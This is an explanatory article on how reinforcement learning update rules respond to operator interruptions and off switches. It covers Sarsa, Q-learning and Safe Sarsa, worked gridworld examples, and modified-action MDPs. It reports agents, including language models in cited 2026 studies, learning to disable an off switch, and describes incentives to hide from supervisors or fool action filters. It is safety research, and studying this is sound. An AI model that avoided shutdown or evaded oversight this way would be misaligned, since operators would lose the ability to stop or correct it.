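# Why practical deep reinforcement learning algorithms blur the line between on-policy and off-policy learning

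## What do on-policy and off-policy mean, and what counts as an interruption or a self-change?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error which actions bring it the most reward. On-policy algorithms learn the value of the behaviour that produced their training data, while off-policy algorithms use the data to learn the value of some other behaviour, usually the best one available. The difference matters when an operator sometimes overrides the agent during training. An on-policy learner's estimates include the effects of the overrides, so the agent may learn to avoid the places where they happen. An off-policy learner can reach the same estimates as it would have without the overrides.

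That is the theory for simple algorithms that keep a table with one number for every combination of situation and action. Deep reinforcement learning replaces the table with a neural network, and the algorithms people run with such networks borrow from both on-policy and off-policy methods. For instance, they may reuse old data and correct only partly for its age. So how strongly they respond to interruptions, or to changes in the agent itself, depends on details that the two labels do not capture.

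### States, rewards and values

Sutton and Barto's standard textbook, *Reinforcement Learning* (2018), describes reinforcement learning as a loop. At each time step the agent receives a state, which describes its situation, and picks an action. One step later it receives a reward, which is a number, and a new state. In the idealised version, a Markov decision process, the probabilities of the next state and reward depend only on the current state and action. Many tasks break into episodes, such as single games of chess. The agent tries to maximise the return, which is the total reward still to come. Designers often discount later rewards, so that a reward k steps from now counts γ^(k−1) times as much as one that arrives at the next step, for some γ between 0 and 1. Setting γ to 1 means no discounting.

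A policy assigns a probability to each action in each state. The action value Q(s, a) is the expected return from taking action a in state s and following a given policy afterwards. An action's value therefore depends on that policy. For example, stepping onto a narrow bridge is a good move for someone who walks straight but a bad one for someone who staggers. The designer of a learning algorithm has to choose which policy to assume when estimating action values.

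Agents must also try actions that look inferior, or they would never discover that an estimate was wrong. In ε-greedy exploration, the common method, the agent picks an action at random with probability ε and otherwise takes the greedy action, the one with the highest current estimate. The random pick can also be the greedy action, so with two actions and ε = 0.1 the agent takes the greedy one 1 − 0.1 + 0.1/2 = 95% of the time.

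Many algorithms adjust an agent's estimates during an episode instead of waiting for the return at the end. Sutton and Barto give the example of a driver who expects a 30-minute trip home but, after 25 minutes, is still in a traffic jam and expects to need another 25. The driver can move the first estimate towards 50 minutes before getting home. Using a later estimate to correct an earlier one is called bootstrapping.

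### One substitution between Sarsa and Q-learning

Q-learning, which Watkins introduced in 1989, and Sarsa, which dates from 1994, both bootstrap. Suppose the agent takes action a in state s, receives reward r and arrives in state s′. Q-learning then changes its estimate like this:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ max_b Q(s′, b) − Q(s, a) ]

and Sarsa like this:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

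The learning rate α, between 0 and 1, sets how far the estimate moves. The part of the bracket before the minus sign is the update target, the number towards which it moves. The rules agree in everything but the next action. Sarsa plugs in a′, the action that the agent actually takes in s′; its name spells out state, action, reward, state, action. Q-learning plugs in whichever action b has the highest estimate there, whether or not the agent goes on to take it. Murphy (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning*, an overview that shares its title with the textbook, derives Q-learning from Sarsa by this single substitution. (Another relative, Expected Sarsa, averages over the possible next actions.)

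Sutton and Barto show the consequence on a grid where the agent walks from a start to a goal beside a cliff. Each step gives a reward of −1, and stepping off the edge gives −100 and sends the agent back to the start. Both algorithms chose a random action 10% of the time (ε = 0.1). Q-learning learned the values of the shortest route, which runs along the edge, so random moves sometimes took its agent off the cliff. Sarsa's values took those falls into account, so its agent settled on a longer path away from the edge. Q-learning collected less reward than Sarsa during training, although its values described the better route. If the experimenters had gradually reduced ε, both would have converged to the optimal path.

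The on-policy answer is easier to picture with a modified environment from Sutton and Barto's textbook. When the agent chooses an action, this environment replaces it with a random one with probability ε. Sutton and Barto prove that the best an agent can do there equals the best it can do in the original environment if it must explore at that rate. On-policy learning treats the agent's random moves much as it would treat randomness in the environment, such as slippery ground, and it can treat an operator's overrides the same way.

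### Whose policy?

The behaviour policy, written μ, is the rule that chose the actions in the training data. The target policy, written π, is the rule whose value the algorithm is learning. Learning is on-policy when the two are the same and off-policy when they differ. Sarsa's target is the exploring policy that the agent follows. Q-learning's target is the greedy policy, while its data can come from an exploring policy or another source. Murphy mentions older versions of the agent's policy and logs from systems that do not learn.

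These definitions take for granted that the agent carries out the actions it picks. An interruption breaks that assumption, because an operator or a safety device replaces the agent's action with another. Orseau and Armstrong (2016), in *Safely Interruptible Agents*, write the result as a mixture. In a state where the operator calls for an interruption, and where the call takes effect with probability θ,

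executed policy = θ × interruption policy + (1 − θ) × own policy.

An agent's own policy is the set of action probabilities it computes. The executed policy gives the probabilities of the actions actually taken. *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* (Langlois and Everitt, 2021) calls these the virtual and empirical policies. It also allows for more elaborate overrides, such as a supervisor who first runs the agent in simulation and blocks it if it misbehaves there.

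When nobody overrides the agent's actions, its own policy and the executed policy are the same, so "the policy the agent is following" has only one meaning. Langlois and Everitt point out that overrides make Sarsa's a′ ambiguous, because it could be an action from the agent's own policy in s′ or the action that was executed. Orseau and Armstrong take it to be the executed action, and "Sarsa" has that meaning here unless a variant has its own name.

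Whether an override counts as something done to the agent or as a feature of the world is partly a matter of choice. Sutton and Barto draw the boundary between agent and environment close around the decision-maker, so anything the agent cannot change at will, including a robot's motors, belongs to the environment. Orseau and Armstrong deliberately put interruptions on the agent's side, so the data look as if the agent had decided by itself to act differently.

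### A corridor with an off switch

*AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) describes a small test world for this problem. The agent crosses a warehouse to a goal worth 50 points and loses one point per step. The shortest route goes through a corridor where, half the time, an interruption holds the agent in place until the episode ends. The agent can disable the interruption by stepping on a button, but this makes its route longer. The designers wanted the agent to leave the button alone, even though pressing it earns the highest score on average.

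The following simplified example is invented, and its figures are calculated rather than taken from experiments. At Start, the agent chooses between Short and Button. Button is a longer route that disables the off switch, gives a reward of 8 and ends the episode. Short gives no reward and leads to Corridor, where the agent chooses between Go, which gives a reward of 10, and Stop, which gives 0. Both end the episode. An operator forces Stop in Corridor with probability θ = 0.5. There is no discounting, and ε is 0.1, so an agent that has learned that Go is better chooses it 95% of the time.

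Inside Corridor, both algorithms learn the same values, 10 for Go and 0 for Stop, since each action has the same result every time. Their values for Short differ. Q-learning's target for Short is 0 + max(10, 0) = 10, whichever action follows. This is higher than Button's value of 8, so the agent takes Short. Sarsa's target is 10 when Go follows and 0 when Stop follows, and Go follows with probability 0.5 × 0.95 = 0.475. The upward and downward corrections cancel on average when the estimate is 0.475 × 10 = 4.75. This is the fixed point of the updates, where the algorithm settles if it converges. It is below 8, so the agent takes Button.

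For other interruption rates Sarsa's value for Short is 9.5 × (1 − θ), which falls below 8 once θ exceeds about 0.16.

| θ | Value of Short, Q-learning | Value of Short, Sarsa | Sarsa's greedy choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 9.5 | Short |
| 0.1 | 10 | 8.55 | Short |
| 0.2 | 10 | 7.6 | Button |
| 0.5 | 10 | 4.75 | Button |
| 0.9 | 10 | 0.95 | Button |

Q-learning's constancy reduces the reward its agent collects. At θ = 0.5, the agent collects 0.95 × 4.75 + 0.05 × 8, or about 4.9 per episode, while the Sarsa agent collects about 7.8. An operator who wants the off switch to keep working will probably accept that loss, but an engineer who wants a robot to plan around its faulty wheel will not.

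### Changes to the agent itself

The faulty wheel is an example of a self-change, in which something alters how the agent will act later. Self-changes come in at least three kinds, which raise different practical problems.

One self-change is a change in the exploration rate. Langlois and Everitt use a gridworld in which the agent can drink a bottle of whisky for a small reward, which makes many of its later moves random. The corridor example shows the same effect without an operator. With θ = 0, Q-learning's value for Short stays at 10, but Sarsa's is 10 × (1 − ε/2), so Button becomes the better choice under Sarsa when the exploration rate ε exceeds 0.4.

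Damage can also change an agent's actions. A worn motor that turns Go into Stop half the time has the same effect as an operator with θ = 0.5, provided the learner records the actual movement rather than the command. Langlois and Everitt use the same formula for actuator damage, human overrides, and the errors introduced when engineers compress a policy to fit weaker hardware.

The learner's own parameter updates also change the policy, as a normal part of learning rather than a fault. Suppose both Corridor actions start with an estimate of 0 and the agent breaks the tie in favour of Stop, so it chooses Go only 5% of the time. The first time it carries out Go and receives 10, the estimate for Go rises above 0, Go becomes the greedy action, and from then on the agent chooses it 95% of the time. If the learner keeps using experience from before that update, it is learning from a policy that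 the agent no longer has.

### How the effect gets in

A learner is sensitive to interruptions or self-changes if they affect what it learns. They can change the fixed point, the states that the data cover, or the noise and speed of learning.

The table above shows the fixed-point route. When θ rises from 0 to 0.5, Sarsa's estimate for Short settles at 4.75 instead of 9.5, however long training lasts. Q-learning's fixed point does not change.

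Coverage can affect Q-learning as well. Sutton and Barto write that it approximates the optimal values "independent of the policy being followed", provided that the agent keeps visiting and updating every pair of state and action. If the operator in the example forces Stop every time (θ = 1), the agent never carries out Go in Corridor, and the estimate for Go keeps its starting value. If that value was 0, Short is worth 0 too, and the Q-learning agent takes Button just as the Sarsa agent does. Orseau and Armstrong rule this case out by keeping the interruption probability below 1 and letting it approach 1 only slowly.

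With neural networks, coverage matters sooner because states share parameters and the network tends to fit frequently visited states best. The lecture slides *Off-policy methods with approximation* split off-policy learning into two problems. The easy one is about the future and concerns the update targets. The other is about the present and concerns which states are updated. An algorithm can have the right targets and still go wrong because interruptions have changed which states the agent visits.

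Interruptions also slow learning and add noise, effects that are easier to overlook. At θ = 0.5 the agent carries out Go on 47.5% of its visits to Corridor instead of 95%, so Q-learning needs about twice as many visits to learn that Go is worth 10. At θ = 0.99 it needs about a hundred times as many. Sarsa's targets for Short also vary more, with a standard deviation of about 5.0 at θ = 0.5 against 2.2 without interruptions, which requires more data or a smaller learning rate. None of this changes what Q-learning learns in the limit, but real training runs stop when the budget runs out. If Q-learning's estimate for Short has only reached 7 by then, its agent takes Button, and an observer could easily think the agent has learned something about the off switch when its learning has only been delayed.

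## Why should a purely off-policy learner ignore interruptions?

Interruptions can slow a Q-learning agent down without changing what it eventually learns. Orseau and Armstrong proved this for agents that keep their estimates in a finite table, while looking for a way to let people stop a learning robot without teaching it to avoid being stopped. In their example, a warehouse robot can sort boxes indoors for a reward of 0.6, or go outside and carry boxes in for a reward of 1. Half the time it rains, and a person has to shut the robot down and carry it back inside. Bringing in the boxes is still more important, but a robot that counts these interruptions as part of the job has a reason to stay inside and sort.

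Orseau and Armstrong warn that deleting the interrupted trips from the training data is likely to introduce its own bias. For example, if people step in only when it rains, the remaining data will include too few rainy trips. Armstrong had earlier proposed giving the agent a compensating reward after an interruption. Orseau and Armstrong's 2016 solution leaves the data and rewards unchanged and treats an interruption as a temporary change in the agent's own behaviour.

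### The interruption scheme

The formula for the executed policy already contains the interruption policy and the probability θ that a call for an interruption takes effect. The full scheme adds an initiation function I, which gives the probability that a situation calls for an interruption, for example because the robot is at the edge of a cliff or someone has pressed a button on a remote control. The formula then becomes:

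executed policy = θ I(s) × interruption policy + (1 − θ I(s)) × own policy.

In the corridor example, I is 1 in Corridor and 0 at Start, and the interruption policy always chooses Stop.

Orseau and Armstrong use θ for the probability that the agent obeys once somebody has pressed the button, not for how often people press it. They require θ to rise towards 1 during training, so that the button eventually works almost every time.

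An agent is safely interruptible, roughly, if it learns to act as though it will never be interrupted again. The formal definition takes an agent that has been learning with interruptions for a while and supposes that the interruptions stop. It then compares the reward the agent would earn from that point on by following its own policy with the reward it would earn by acting optimally. The agent's own policy is safely interruptible if the gap between these two amounts shrinks to zero over time for every initiation function and every interruption policy, given some suitable schedule on which θ rises to 1. (A weaker version requires only the average gap to vanish.) An agent that seeks interruptions can fail just as one that avoids them can, since both give up reward that an uninterrupted agent could have had.

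The problem exists only for agents that keep learning while people interrupt them. If the designers train an agent to the optimal policy and freeze it before connecting the button, the agent trivially satisfies the definition.

### When avoiding the button pays

Orseau and Armstrong use a two-state world to show how an agent can fail. In the first state, action b gives a reward of 0.9 and leaves the agent where it is, while action a gives 1 and moves it to the second state. In the second state, action a gives 1 again, but an interruption forces the agent to take action b, which gives 0. The discount γ is 0.5.

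Without interruptions, the best plan is to always take *a*, which is worth 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + … = 2. Always taking *b* is worth 0.9 × 2 = 1.8.

Now let θ be 0.5. An agent that tries to take a every time still gets 1 on the first step. On the second step it gets 1 only half the time, which contributes 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. Without further interruptions, the remaining steps would add 0.5, for a total of 1.75. Later interruptions reduce this total, so the true value is less than 1.75, and a higher θ lowers it further. Staying in the first state is still worth 1.8, because no interruptions happen there.

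Under these interruptions, the agent earns the most it can by taking b forever. Without interruptions, this policy would fall short of the best one by 2 − 1.8 = 0.2 at every step. An algorithm that is good at maximising the reward it actually receives will learn to take b, and will fail the definition as a result.

### Where θ enters the update

Q-learning passes because an action value is conditional on the action. The value of Go in Corridor is the return that follows when Go happens. An operator who forces Stop makes Go happen less often but does not change what follows it. Given the state and the executed action, the reward and the next state have the same probabilities at any θ. The only other term in Q-learning's update target is the highest estimate in the next state, which does not depend on the action the agent takes there.

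The proof puts this in terms of a Bellman operator, a function that takes a whole table of estimates q and returns the table of average update targets. For Q-learning it is

(Hq)(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ E[ max_b q(s′, b) ],

where E averages over the possible next states s′. There is no θ in it. When γ is below 1, H is also a contraction: if two tables differ by at most 4 in any entry and γ is 0.5, their images under H differ by at most 2. Repeated application therefore draws every table towards a single fixed point, the table of optimal values.

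In practice, Q-learning updates one entry at a time from noisy samples, but an older convergence theorem shows that it still reaches the same fixed point with probability 1 if the agent keeps trying every action in every state. As the exploration rate falls to zero, the agent's own policy becomes greedy with respect to those values, and therefore optimal. Interruptions change the order and frequency of the updates, but not the values they move toward.

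Sarsa's target contains the next executed action, which may be the operator's. Once exploration has faded, its Bellman operator is

(H_INT q)(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ E[ θ I(s′) q_INT(s′) + (1 − θ I(s′)) max_b q(s′, b) ],

where q_INT(s′) is the average estimate for the actions that the interruption policy would take in s′. Orseau and Armstrong show that this operator is a contraction too, apart from an error that vanishes with exploration. So Sarsa does settle down, but on a table that depends on θ. In the corridor, its value for Short tends to 10 × (1 − θ) as exploration fades, which heads for 0 as the button becomes more reliable. The two-state world completes the proof that Sarsa is not safely interruptible.

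Gradually reducing exploration would have led Sarsa to the optimal path in the cliff example, but it does not help here because the interruptions become more reliable over time.

The repair, which Orseau and Armstrong call Safe Sarsa, changes one term. When the agent arrives in s′, the learner draws an action a″ from the agent's own policy and uses it in the target, whether or not the agent carries it out:

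Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ Q(s′, a″) − Q(s, a) ].

In the corridor with ε = 0.1, a″ is Go 95% of the time at any θ. Safe Sarsa's value for Short is therefore 9.5 whether the operator steps in never, half the time or nearly always, and the agent takes Short. Exploration still affects this value, because a″ comes from the exploring policy. If ε rose above 0.4, the value would fall below 8 and the agent would switch to Button, as it would under ordinary Sarsa without an operator. Safe Sarsa's values thus reflect the agent's own random moves but not the operator's overrides, while ordinary Sarsa's reflect both.

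Langlois and Everitt later extended the Q-learning result from interruptions to any rule that changes the agent's actions, including rules that inspect the policy first. But an agent that learns as if its chosen actions always went through has no incentive to avoid damaging its own motors.

### What the guarantee requires

The theorems assume a finite number of states and actions, bounded rewards, and a world in which the agent can get from any state to any other. The learning rates must shrink slowly enough that their sum is infinite, but fast enough that the sum of their squares is finite. The first condition lets the estimates move as far as they need to, and the second makes the effect of noise die out.

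The hardest condition to meet is that the agent must try every action in every state infinitely often, even as it explores less and the operator overrides it more. Orseau and Armstrong give two schedules that meet this condition. In one, after n visits to a state, the exploration rate is c/√n and θ is 1 − c′/√n, with constants c and c′ of at most 1. The probability of an exploratory move that the operator doesn't override is then at least cc′/n. The sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … grows without limit, so such moves never stop happening. With both constants at 1, they occur on about one visit in 10,000 once the agent has visited the state 10,000 times. If the exploration rate and 1 − θ each fell like 1/n instead, the sum of their products would be finite and the agent could permanently stop trying an action.

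In the other schedule, the exploration rate is c/log t and θ is 1 − c′/log t, where t counts all steps. With c′ = 1, about 7% of calls for an interruption fail after a million steps, and about 5% after a billion. A smaller c′ makes the button more reliable from the start but makes free exploration rarer. Few operators would accept an emergency stop that sometimes fails by design. But the schedules cover the worst case, where someone may try to interrupt the agent at every step. If people interrupt rarely, or only in a few states that the agent can also learn about in other ways, ordinary training provides plenty of uninterrupted experience.

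For Q-learning to ignore interruptions, they must also override the agent's action rather than change what follows it. Suppose that in the corridor example the operator does not force Stop but, half the time, removes the agent as soon as it leaves Start, before it reaches Corridor. Short then leads to Corridor in half the episodes and to an immediate end with reward 0 in the others. Q-learning's value for Short becomes 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0 = 5, and the agent takes Button. Q-learning learns what follows an action, and removing the agent changes what follows Short, even though it looks much like forcing Stop from outside. The rained-on robot has the same problem if its data record a trip outside that ends back in the warehouse.

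Orseau and Armstrong leave open whether all algorithms can easily be made safely interruptible. Their example is policy search, which adjusts the policy directly according to the rewards it brings instead of deriving it from a table of action values. They also set aside scheduled interruptions, such as a nightly shutdown at 2 a.m., which a useful agent would have to take into account so that it could finish or secure its work beforehand. But the idea does extend beyond tables. They modify an idealised agent that no computer could run and prove that it satisfies the weaker definition in every deterministic environment that a computer could simulate.

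The agent must also perceive its state correctly. Earlier work assumed this, as Åslund, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2018) point out in *Virtuously Safe Reinforcement Learning*. They add an adversary who can create dangerous situations, and show that designers must then trade the probability of learning the optimal policy against the probability of escaping the danger.

An agent can behave badly after an interruption even if interruptions did not affect its learning. In *Interruption-Aware Recurrent Reinforcement Learning for UAS Navigation Under Temporary Overrides*, Conrad, Panda and colleagues (2026) studied simulated drones whose policies carry a memory from one step to the next, because the sensors show only part of the traffic. During an override, the memory keeps updating on observations from manoeuvres that the policy did not choose. The drones collided more often after they regained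 control. A network designed to take account of the override cut those collisions by 74%. A better update rule would not have helped, because the problem did not involve value estimates.

### A test for one update at a time

The theorems compare an agent with the optimal policy, which is awkward for algorithms that may never reach it. El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and colleagues (2017), in *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, put forward a condition on the single update. They call a learning rule neutral if it meets two requirements:

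- The update function does not depend on θ.
- Given the state, the executed action and the current value estimates, the experience that the learner uses does not depend on θ either.

A single agent with a neutral update rule and enough exploration satisfies one version of safe interruptibility, even if it never becomes optimal. One can test whether a rule is neutral by listing everything that goes into an update and checking whether the operator could have influenced each item once the state and action are fixed.

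| Learning rule | What goes into an update | Neutral? |
|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | s, a, r, s′ | Yes |
| Sarsa | s, a, r, s′ and the next executed action | No |
| Safe Sarsa | s, a, r, s′ and an action drawn from the own policy | Yes |
| Q-learning with a penalty for each interruption | s, a, r, s′, with the penalty inside r | No |

An off-policy learner can still learn to avoid interruptions if its reward penalises them. This matters in robotics, where engineers often want the machine to learn from being stopped. In *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions*, Pronovost, Khetarpal and Srinivasa (2026) train an agent this way, using an off-policy algorithm related to Q-learning and a reward of −1 for each step on which a supervisor hits the emergency stop and 0 otherwise. They also show how this can go wrong. In a simulated landing task, the supervisor intervened when the craft descended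 too fast near the ground, and an earlier method that optimised only for avoiding interventions learned to stay away from the ground altogether.

With several agents, neutrality is not enough. El Mhamdi and colleagues describe two Q-learners, A and B, that each choose 0 or 1 and get a reward of 1 if they match. B currently prefers 1, and interruptions also force B to play 1. When A plays 0, it gets a reward only if B explores, picks 0 and is not interrupted, which has probability (ε/2)(1 − θ). A's expected reward for playing 0 therefore depends on θ. The dependence disappears if A can see what B did and learns values for pairs of actions. It also disappears if both agents receive a signal when an interruption happens and discard those steps. Discarding works here because interruptions under this scheme affect the outcome only through the agents' actions. If people interrupted in response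 to outcomes, as with the rain, discarding those steps would bias the data.

Neutrality does not address which states the agent visits. El Mhamdi and colleagues acknowledge that when learning could converge to more than one solution, the states that interruptions push an agent towards may determine which one it reaches. They expect neural networks to overfit those states and leave that case to future work.

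### The first check with neural networks

Leike and colleagues ran the first such check in 2017, using Rainbow and A2C, which were both recent at the time. Rainbow is an improved version of DQN, which is Q-learning with a neural network in place of the table. A2C is an on-policy method that adjusts its policy directly using a learned value estimate, so it belongs to the family that Orseau and Armstrong had left open. Both used small networks with two hidden layers of 100 units. Each algorithm trained for 1 million steps in each gridworld, from 20 random starting points. The experimenters then dropped the worst-performing quarter of the runs.

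In the off-switch gridworld, the detour over the button lowers the agent's score by 4 points. A2C learned to press the button. Rainbow did not, in line with the theory, but Leike and colleagues first had to change their code so that Rainbow learned from the action executed instead of the one the agent had proposed. They also restricted Rainbow to targets with a single observed reward, since targets with more would have made it partly on-policy.

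The whisky gridworld tests how an agent handles a change to its own behavior. The agent gets 50 points for reaching the goal and 5 for drinking the whisky, but drinking also raises its exploration rate to 0.9. Rainbow drank the whisky because it estimated values as if it would walk straight to the goal afterwards, which would have made the 5 points a pure gain. When the experimenters replaced Rainbow's Q-learning update with Sarsa's, the agent learned to walk around the flask. They did not run A2C here because it does not use ε-greedy exploration.

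The whisky result is stronger evidence than the off-switch result because the two versions of Rainbow differ only in the update rule. A2C and Rainbow differ in many other ways, including how they explore and whether they reuse old data, and the published off-switch results do not include the Sarsa version. The off-switch result therefore fits the theory but doesn't show that the update rule caused the difference. Leike and colleagues also dropped the worst runs because A2C was unstable, with its policy sometimes losing its randomness too early, so the results describe training that went reasonably well. The interruption probability stayed at 0.5, although the theorems allow interruptions to be nearly certain.

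No one appears to have published a rerun of A2C or Rainbow on these two gridworlds since 2024. Researchers have tested language models on them instead, which is a different experiment. In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, Çağatan and Zhao (2026) tested four models on a text version without training them on it. One of them, Qwen3-235B-Thinking, scored well on the off-switch task, but only because it misidentified the interruption tile as an object to collect and walked into it. They also trained smaller models by reinforcement learning, but on four other gridworlds.

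Gallego (2026), in *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals*, let models rewrite their own instructions after seeing how they had done. Claude Sonnet 4.6 took the 12-step route over the button from the start, scoring 38 points instead of 42, and kept doing so when it could reflect only on its rewards. With the same reward-only feedback, it stopped drinking the whisky after one round. This matches the behavior of an on-policy learner, but the model's parameters never changed, and it pressed the button even without feedback. It stopped pressing the button when it received a warning for each unsafe action.

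In *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026), Carissa Cullen and colleagues return to training deep reinforcement learning agents in gridworlds with shutdown buttons, but with a different remedy. An agent there can press a button to make the game last longer. They designed a reward that encourages the agent to choose at random between short and long games while still doing well in whichever it gets. The trained agents came close to the best possible scores on both counts. Their indifference comes from the reward, so it does not depend on a neutral update rule.

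## Does the label on-policy or off-policy settle how a learner reacts?

Leike and colleagues attributed their whisky result to the difference between on-policy and off-policy algorithms. In their account, an off-policy algorithm learns the best policy on the assumption that the agent can follow it, while an on-policy algorithm adapts to the flaws of the policy the agent really has. Safe Sarsa fits this account badly, because it takes its next action from the agent's current policy, as on-policy algorithms do, but ignores the operator. Expected Sarsa is a clearer problem for the account, because one line of its code determines whether it is on-policy or off-policy.

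### Averaging over the next action

Sarsa's update target contains a single next action, which depends partly on chance. Expected Sarsa uses an average over all the actions the agent could take next:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ Σ_b π(b | s′) Q(s′, b) − Q(s, a) ].

Here π(b | s′) is the probability that the policy π picks action b in state s′. *Insights in Reinforcement Learning* (van Hasselt, 2011) argues that a learner has to sample rewards and next states because it has no model of them, but does not need to sample its own next action because the program must already have the action probabilities to choose one.

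Van Hasselt proves that the two algorithms' targets have the same mean and that Expected Sarsa's vary less. For a given next state, the difference in variance equals the variance of the next action's value, Σ_b π(b | s′) Q(s′, b)² minus the square of the average value. The gain is therefore largest when the agent explores a lot and its actions differ widely in value. In Corridor without an operator, the values are 10 and 0 and their probabilities are 0.95 and 0.05, so the difference is 95 − 90.25 = 4.75, or a standard deviation of about 2.2. Once the estimates have settled, Expected Sarsa's target for Short is always 9.5.

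Steadier targets permit a higher learning rate. *A theoretical and empirical analysis of Expected Sarsa* (Van Seijen, Van Hasselt and colleagues, 2009) points out that Expected Sarsa's updates have no variance in a deterministic environment, so the learning rate can be 1. At that rate, Sarsa's estimate for Short would keep jumping between 10 and 0. On the cliff grid, Expected Sarsa earned more than both Sarsa and Q-learning at every learning rate tested. At high learning rates, Sarsa's estimates eventually diverged, and its agent did worse over 100,000 episodes than over the first 100.

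The policy π in the update need not be the one that produced the data. Van Hasselt calls the method General Q-learning when the designer can choose any π. It becomes on-policy Expected Sarsa when π is the behaviour policy, and Q-learning when π is the greedy policy, because the average then equals the highest estimate. For any fixed π, the estimates converge to the values of π, as long as the agent keeps trying every action in every state.

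Suppose the operator now forces Stop in Corridor half the time. Expected Sarsa can average over either the agent's own policy or the executed policy. Averaging over the agent's own policy gives Short a value of 0.95 × 10 = 9.5, so the agent takes Short. Averaging over the executed policy gives Short a value of 0.475 × 10 = 4.75, so the agent takes Button.

A programmer will normally write the version of Expected Sarsa that gives 9.5, because the program already has the agent's own probabilities. It would have to estimate the operator's, for example by counting how often Go has actually happened in Corridor. Ordinary Sarsa needs no estimate because it uses whatever action took place. The proof that the two algorithms have the same mean assumes that the next action comes from the policy used in the average, so it fails when somebody overrides the agent. Most textbooks would classify both algorithms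 as on-policy, but they react differently to the off switch, with Sarsa settling at 4.75 and Expected Sarsa, as people usually program it, at 9.5.

### A decision process with modified actions

Langlois and Everitt built a general framework for such cases, the modified-action Markov decision process. It adds one function, P_A(a | π, s), to an ordinary Markov decision process. This function gives the probability that the agent executes action a in state s when its own policy is π. If nobody interferes, P_A(a | π, s) equals π(a | s). In Corridor with θ = 0.5, the agent executes Go with half the probability that its own policy gives. A safety filter that forbids certain actions sets their probabilities to zero and scales up the rest. If the policy gives three actions 50%, 30% and 20%, and the filter forbids the first, the agent executes the other two 60% and 40% of the time.

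Because the function takes the whole policy as its input, it is more general than Orseau and Armstrong's interruption scheme. It can describe a supervisor who examines a neural network's activations and lets the agent proceed only if they look acceptable.

Training can favour policies that steer towards states with less of this kind of interference, for example by hiding from a supervisor or disabling an off switch. Langlois and Everitt call this an adversarial state incentive. Training can also favour policies that avoid interference at the moment it would happen, by choosing actions that do not set off the filter or by looking harmless on inspection. They call this an adversarial policy incentive, and mention an earlier experiment by Saunders and colleagues in which an agent learned to produce inputs that fooled a learned filter on its actions.

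An agent can have an "incentive" in the technical sense used here without having any concept of a supervisor. Langlois and Everitt draw a causal diagram of what an objective optimises and trace the routes by which interference can affect the reward. One route runs through the policy, because training adjusts the policy in response to the interference, and another bypasses it. The objective allows a policy incentive if the two routes meet before the policy has influenced any state, and a state incentive if they meet at a state or later. If the diagram has no such pair of routes, the objective provides no incentive to respond to the interference.

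### Four training objectives

The usual objectives of reinforcement learning lead to the same optimal behaviour in an ordinary Markov decision process, but they can lead to different behaviour when something modifies the agent's actions.

Reward maximisation means choosing the policy with the highest expected return, including the effects of any interference with the agent's actions. Evolution strategies do this by trying many slightly different policies and moving towards those that score well, without looking at individual states or actions. Interference lowers the score, so this objective creates both incentives.

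Q-learning's objective is a Bellman-optimal policy, which is greedy with respect to the fixed point of the operator H from the interruption proof. H does not contain P_A or θ, so the solution is the policy that would be optimal if nobody interfered, and neither incentive arises.

Sarsa's equation averages over the next action a′, where Q-learning's takes the maximum. If a′ comes from the agent's own policy, Langlois and Everitt call the objective the virtual policy value and the algorithm Virtual Sarsa. Orseau and Armstrong call the same update Safe Sarsa. P_A does not appear here either. If the policy is also greedy with respect to its own values, the solution is the same as Q-learning's, and the agent again has neither incentive.

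If a′ is the action the agent executes, the objective is the empirical policy value and the algorithm is Empirical Sarsa, or plain Sarsa in the sense used so far. For a fixed policy, its values correctly give the expected return of executing a now and having later actions modified as usual. But the agent then picks the action with the highest value as though it were certain to execute that action, so it accounts for changes to its later actions but not to the current one. Empirical Sarsa therefore has a state incentive but no policy incentive.

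A variant of the corridor separates these objectives. Suppose the operator can read the agent's policy and forces Stop half the time only if the policy chooses Go with a probability above 0.9. Leaving exploration aside, the calculated results are:

| Objective | Choice at Start | Own probability of Go in Corridor | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward maximisation | Short | 0.9 | 9 |
| Bellman optimality | Short | 1 | 5 |
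| Virtual policy value | Short | 1 | 5 |
| Empirical policy value | Button | 1 | 8 |

The reward maximiser stays just within the operator's limit. Empirical Sarsa cannot find this policy because in Corridor it values Go at 10 and Stop at 0, so it always chooses Go. The operator's intervention then lowers its value for Short to 5, so it disables the switch. Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa trigger the override every time. In an experiment where a supervisor first tests the policy in simulation, Langlois and Everitt found that only the reward maximiser learned to behave well in the test and exploit a flawed reward outside it. They argue that Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa may be preferable despite their lower scores, since the supervisor can see at once that something is wrong with the reward.

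An objective describes where an algorithm would end up, but not whether it gets there. For agents that store their estimates in a table, a single theorem covers Q-learning and both forms of Sarsa, since they differ only in how they pick the next action, a′. The estimates converge to the solution, if one exists, as long as the rule for picking a′ converges and the usual conditions on learning rates and exploration hold.

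### An objective without a solution

Empirical Sarsa is the one algorithm that may have no stable policy. Langlois and Everitt prove this with an environment that has one state, three actions and a discount γ of 0.9. Actions 1 and 2 end the episode, with rewards of 2 and −2 respectively. Action 3 gives a reward of 1 and returns the agent to the same state. If the policy chooses action 3 with certainty, an override makes the agent execute action 2 instead. Otherwise, the agent executes the action it chose.

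A solution needs a policy that is greedy with respect to its own values. Such a policy never chooses action 2, which is always worth less than action 1. So it must choose action 3 with some probability p and action 1 the rest of the time.

Suppose p is below 1. Nothing interferes, and the value of action 3, written x, satisfies

x = 1 + 0.9 × [ (1 − p) × 2 + p × x ], which gives x = (2.8 − 1.8p) / (1 − 0.9p).

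This is 2.8 when p is 0, about 3.5 when p is 0.5, and close to 10 when p is close to 1. It is always above 2, so a greedy policy would choose action 3 with certainty. That contradicts the assumption that p is below 1.

Suppose instead that p is 1. The override now applies at the next step, and action 3 is worth 1 + 0.9 × (−2) = −0.8. Action 1, at 2, is better, so a greedy policy would never choose action 3. That contradicts the assumption that p is 1, and no other values of p remain. (The algebra printed in the paper differs slightly, but the conclusion is the same.)

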